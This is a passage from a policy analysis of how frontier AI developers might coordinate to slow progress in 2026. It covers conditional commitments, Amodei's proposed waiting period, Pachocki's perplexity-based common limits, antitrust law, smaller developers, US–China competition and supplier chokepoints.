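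Refusing to slow also becomes more attractive as more developers agree to do it. Among eight equal developers, each has a 12.5 percent chance of being first. If four stop for good, the chance for each of the others doubles, and if seven stop, the last one is certain to lead. So the last holdout, whose participation would delay the frontier most, also has the most to gain by staying out. With two developers, either one can expect the other to continue at full speed if it refuses to slow. With eight, a company may expect the other seven to slow down without it, and hope to get both a safer world and first place.

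### Conditional commitments

A company can try to avoid the disadvantage of slowing first by promising to slow if others do. Anthropic made such a promise in June 2026, on condition that "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. OpenAI made an earlier promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the charter as evidence that OpenAI worried about a race late in development with too little time for precautions.

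Such promises can fail even if everyone means them. If eight companies each promise to slow down only once the other seven have, no company's condition is ever met. Something like this happened in 2023, when an open letter asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

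Clark (2026) describes a mathematical model of two firms in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, in which the outcome depends on trust. With low trust, the firms always race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, and a tenfold improvement in the odds that a firm is rational cuts the chance of an endless race about a hundredfold. In between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Conditional commitments are most useful in this middle range, since they can change what a firm expects. Clark concludes that slowing down would require transparency about AI development and tools to verify what companies report.

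One remedy is a pledge that takes effect for everyone on the same day, once enough companies have signed, as many treaties do. If it requires all eight companies, a single refusal blocks it. If six are enough, each company may hope to be one of the two left out. If the pledge instead refers to "developers at or near the frontier", that could mean two companies or nine, and a company that counts Chinese rivals among them may never have to act. That makes its promise easy to give and weak evidence that it is willing to slow down.

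Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different order in September. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. On that view, companies would slow first and agree on terms later. None would have to wait for a condition to be met, but the first to slow would have no assurance that others would follow.

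### The proposals of 2026

"Pacing the Frontier," the employees' petition of July 28, asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case they are ever needed, Fortune (2026) reported. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the text that Clark reproduced, the purpose is to have "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios.

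The petition commits no company to anything, but its signatures show where support was strongest. On the day it came out, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at all other employers. These four companies were also the only ones within six months of the frontier in June. Few employees of the companies next closest to the frontier had signed, though some of those employees work under governments that might not welcome their signing.

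Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Anthropic's own rule sets a wait of 14 days, and Global News, in *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, took the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. A company that waits alone falls behind rivals that use their newest models immediately, but a law would make those rivals wait too.

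The wait would slow research less than its length suggests, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the wait using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Even the longer wait would gain only about a third of the extra year that Amodei hopes for. Still, that is a reasonable gain from a rule that stops no training, if the group's model is right about how fast AI will speed up research.

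### A shared limit on capability

On November 22, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, with lower values meaning better predictions. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, measured on some of its own code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8.

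Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is a forecast, not his proposed limit, and that no companies had agreed to a limit. Altman supported the idea of common limits, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

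Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the measure would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than OpenAI, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 1.0 and 0.77 per token. OpenAI employees replied that it would be easy to adjust for this. Davidmanheim's point was partly about good faith, since a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

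In a comment there, Zach Stein-Perlman made more basic objections. A developer could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about, and a limit on pretraining would not restrict later training. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the limit, so progress could jump once it ended. He preferred a cap on computing power, and his second choice was a delay before deployment.

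A shared limit would also change how many developers are near the frontier, because the leader stops when it reaches the limit while the others continue until they reach it too. If the limit had been set at the level of the best model of June 2026 and lasted a year, all nine developers could have reached it at their old pace. Nobody would have had a lead when the limit ended, and one developer slowing alone then would have achieved almost nothing. If the Chinese developers had not joined, Alibaba would have passed the limit after six and a half months.

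Other plans would stop capability work altogether. The simplest of the four options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a compulsory, temporary pause on American developers improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* describes a proposal by Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that AI stays under human control.

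| Proposal | What it would restrict | Whom it would bind | Who would remain outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Nobody | Everyone |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Anthropic now, for 14 days; American developers under a US law | The four Chinese developers in the June count |
| Pachocki's common limits | Models beyond an agreed level | Developers that agree, none so far | Any developer that refuses |
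| AI Futures Project's first option | All improvement of frontier models | American developers | The four Chinese developers |
| Rice's freeze | Training and release of new models | American and Chinese developers | Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral |

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause could be seen as an agreement to limit output. Felstead adds that even a court that weighed both sides might not accept safety as a defense. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers, who had defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying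 that price competition endangered the public.

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact is the riskiest arrangement, and the features that would make it work, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, would also help prove in court that it exists. As a middle course, each company could sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order pauses. This would be easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

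In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI, which would mean slower improvements to the subscriptions the customers pay for, WKAR reported. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had all publicly supported a slowdown, but WKAR noted that they did not agree on how to achieve one. Support for the same general idea is weaker evidence of a deal than a common schedule or limit would be. A formal version of Pachocki's proposal would give such plaintiffs a much better case.

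Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on which safety agreements they would allow. Anthropic had asked for such guidance in 2024. Even with guidance, private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages, and state attorneys general are not bound by federal enforcement policy. A law that required developers to stop at specified levels of capability would largely remove the antitrust risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

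### Smaller developers

Developers further behind complain that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimated that its model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told WKAR that in a freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share." Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would lock in their advantages in computing power, money and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expected smaller rivals to sell themselves or go out of business.

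The complaint is sound if everyone has to stop, because a six-month gap then stays at six months throughout the freeze while the leaders keep collecting revenue. It is weaker against Pachocki's limits, which would let followers catch up. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same wording would not hold back companies further behind.

Exempting smaller developers from a freeze would limit what it achieves. If Bellamy's estimate is right and his institute could keep its pace without learning from the leaders, a freeze that exempted it could delay the frontier by no more than six months. Exempting only developers more than a year behind would limit the freeze much less. But some companies that call themselves small would then have to stop, and those closest to the frontier would have the strongest commercial reasons to object.

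### The US government and China

The US government rejected a slowdown in September because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Donald Trump wrote that only China was happy about a slowdown.

Bessent's argument holds for a long pause but not for every slowdown. A joint American pause of six weeks would have used up less than a quarter of the 6.5-month lead in the June scores. If the lead in the most dangerous abilities is shorter, or China has better models that it has not released, American developers could not pause for as long without losing their lead. Repeated pauses would also use up the lead.

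Amodei wants to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead, which would leave more room to slow down, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate. He would accept an agreement only if cheating were certain to be detected or could not decide a war. That condition rules out most long pauses until verification improves, but it would allow small steps, such as the two countries reporting incidents to each other.

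American states could act without the federal government. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter in most areas. A large state could regulate every developer that wants to do business there, including foreign ones, but it could hardly stop a Chinese company from training models in China.

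### Slowing the suppliers

If all developers depend on the same supplier, that supplier could slow the whole field. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical AI industry in which one company makes the chips, another makes the operating systems, a third collects data, a fourth trains basic models and a fifth refines them. Any of the five could slow the rest if it became worried, because they would have no competing supplier. None could stop progress, since there are other ways to improve AI. AI Impacts therefore prefers an industry with few competitors at each stage and different companies at different stages, which is roughly the opposite of what competition law encourages.

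Many developers are usually harder to slow together than a few, but a shared chipmaker can change that. If eight developers all buy from one chipmaker and it slows its supply, all eight slow together, and none gains a lead by refusing. This works only if nobody has another source. Google designs its own AI chips, so a chipmaker that cut off the others might put Google in the lead, and Chinese developers can buy some chips at home. The supplier would also be giving up sales to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others.

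Withholding new chips would take time to have an effect, because developers would keep the ones they have. In Gan's model, growth in computing power doubles the pace of research every year. If deliveries to every developer stopped for a year, the pace would stay constant. By the end of that year, the frontier would be almost three months behind where it would otherwise have been, compared with twelve months if every developer had stopped work.

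A government could instead act through the suppliers, by limiting sales or requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. It would then have fewer companies to supervise than if it dealt with each developer. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) warn that using computing power to govern AI can also concentrate power. Whoever decides which developers get chips could favor some over others, and smaller companies would have even more reason to fear being locked out.
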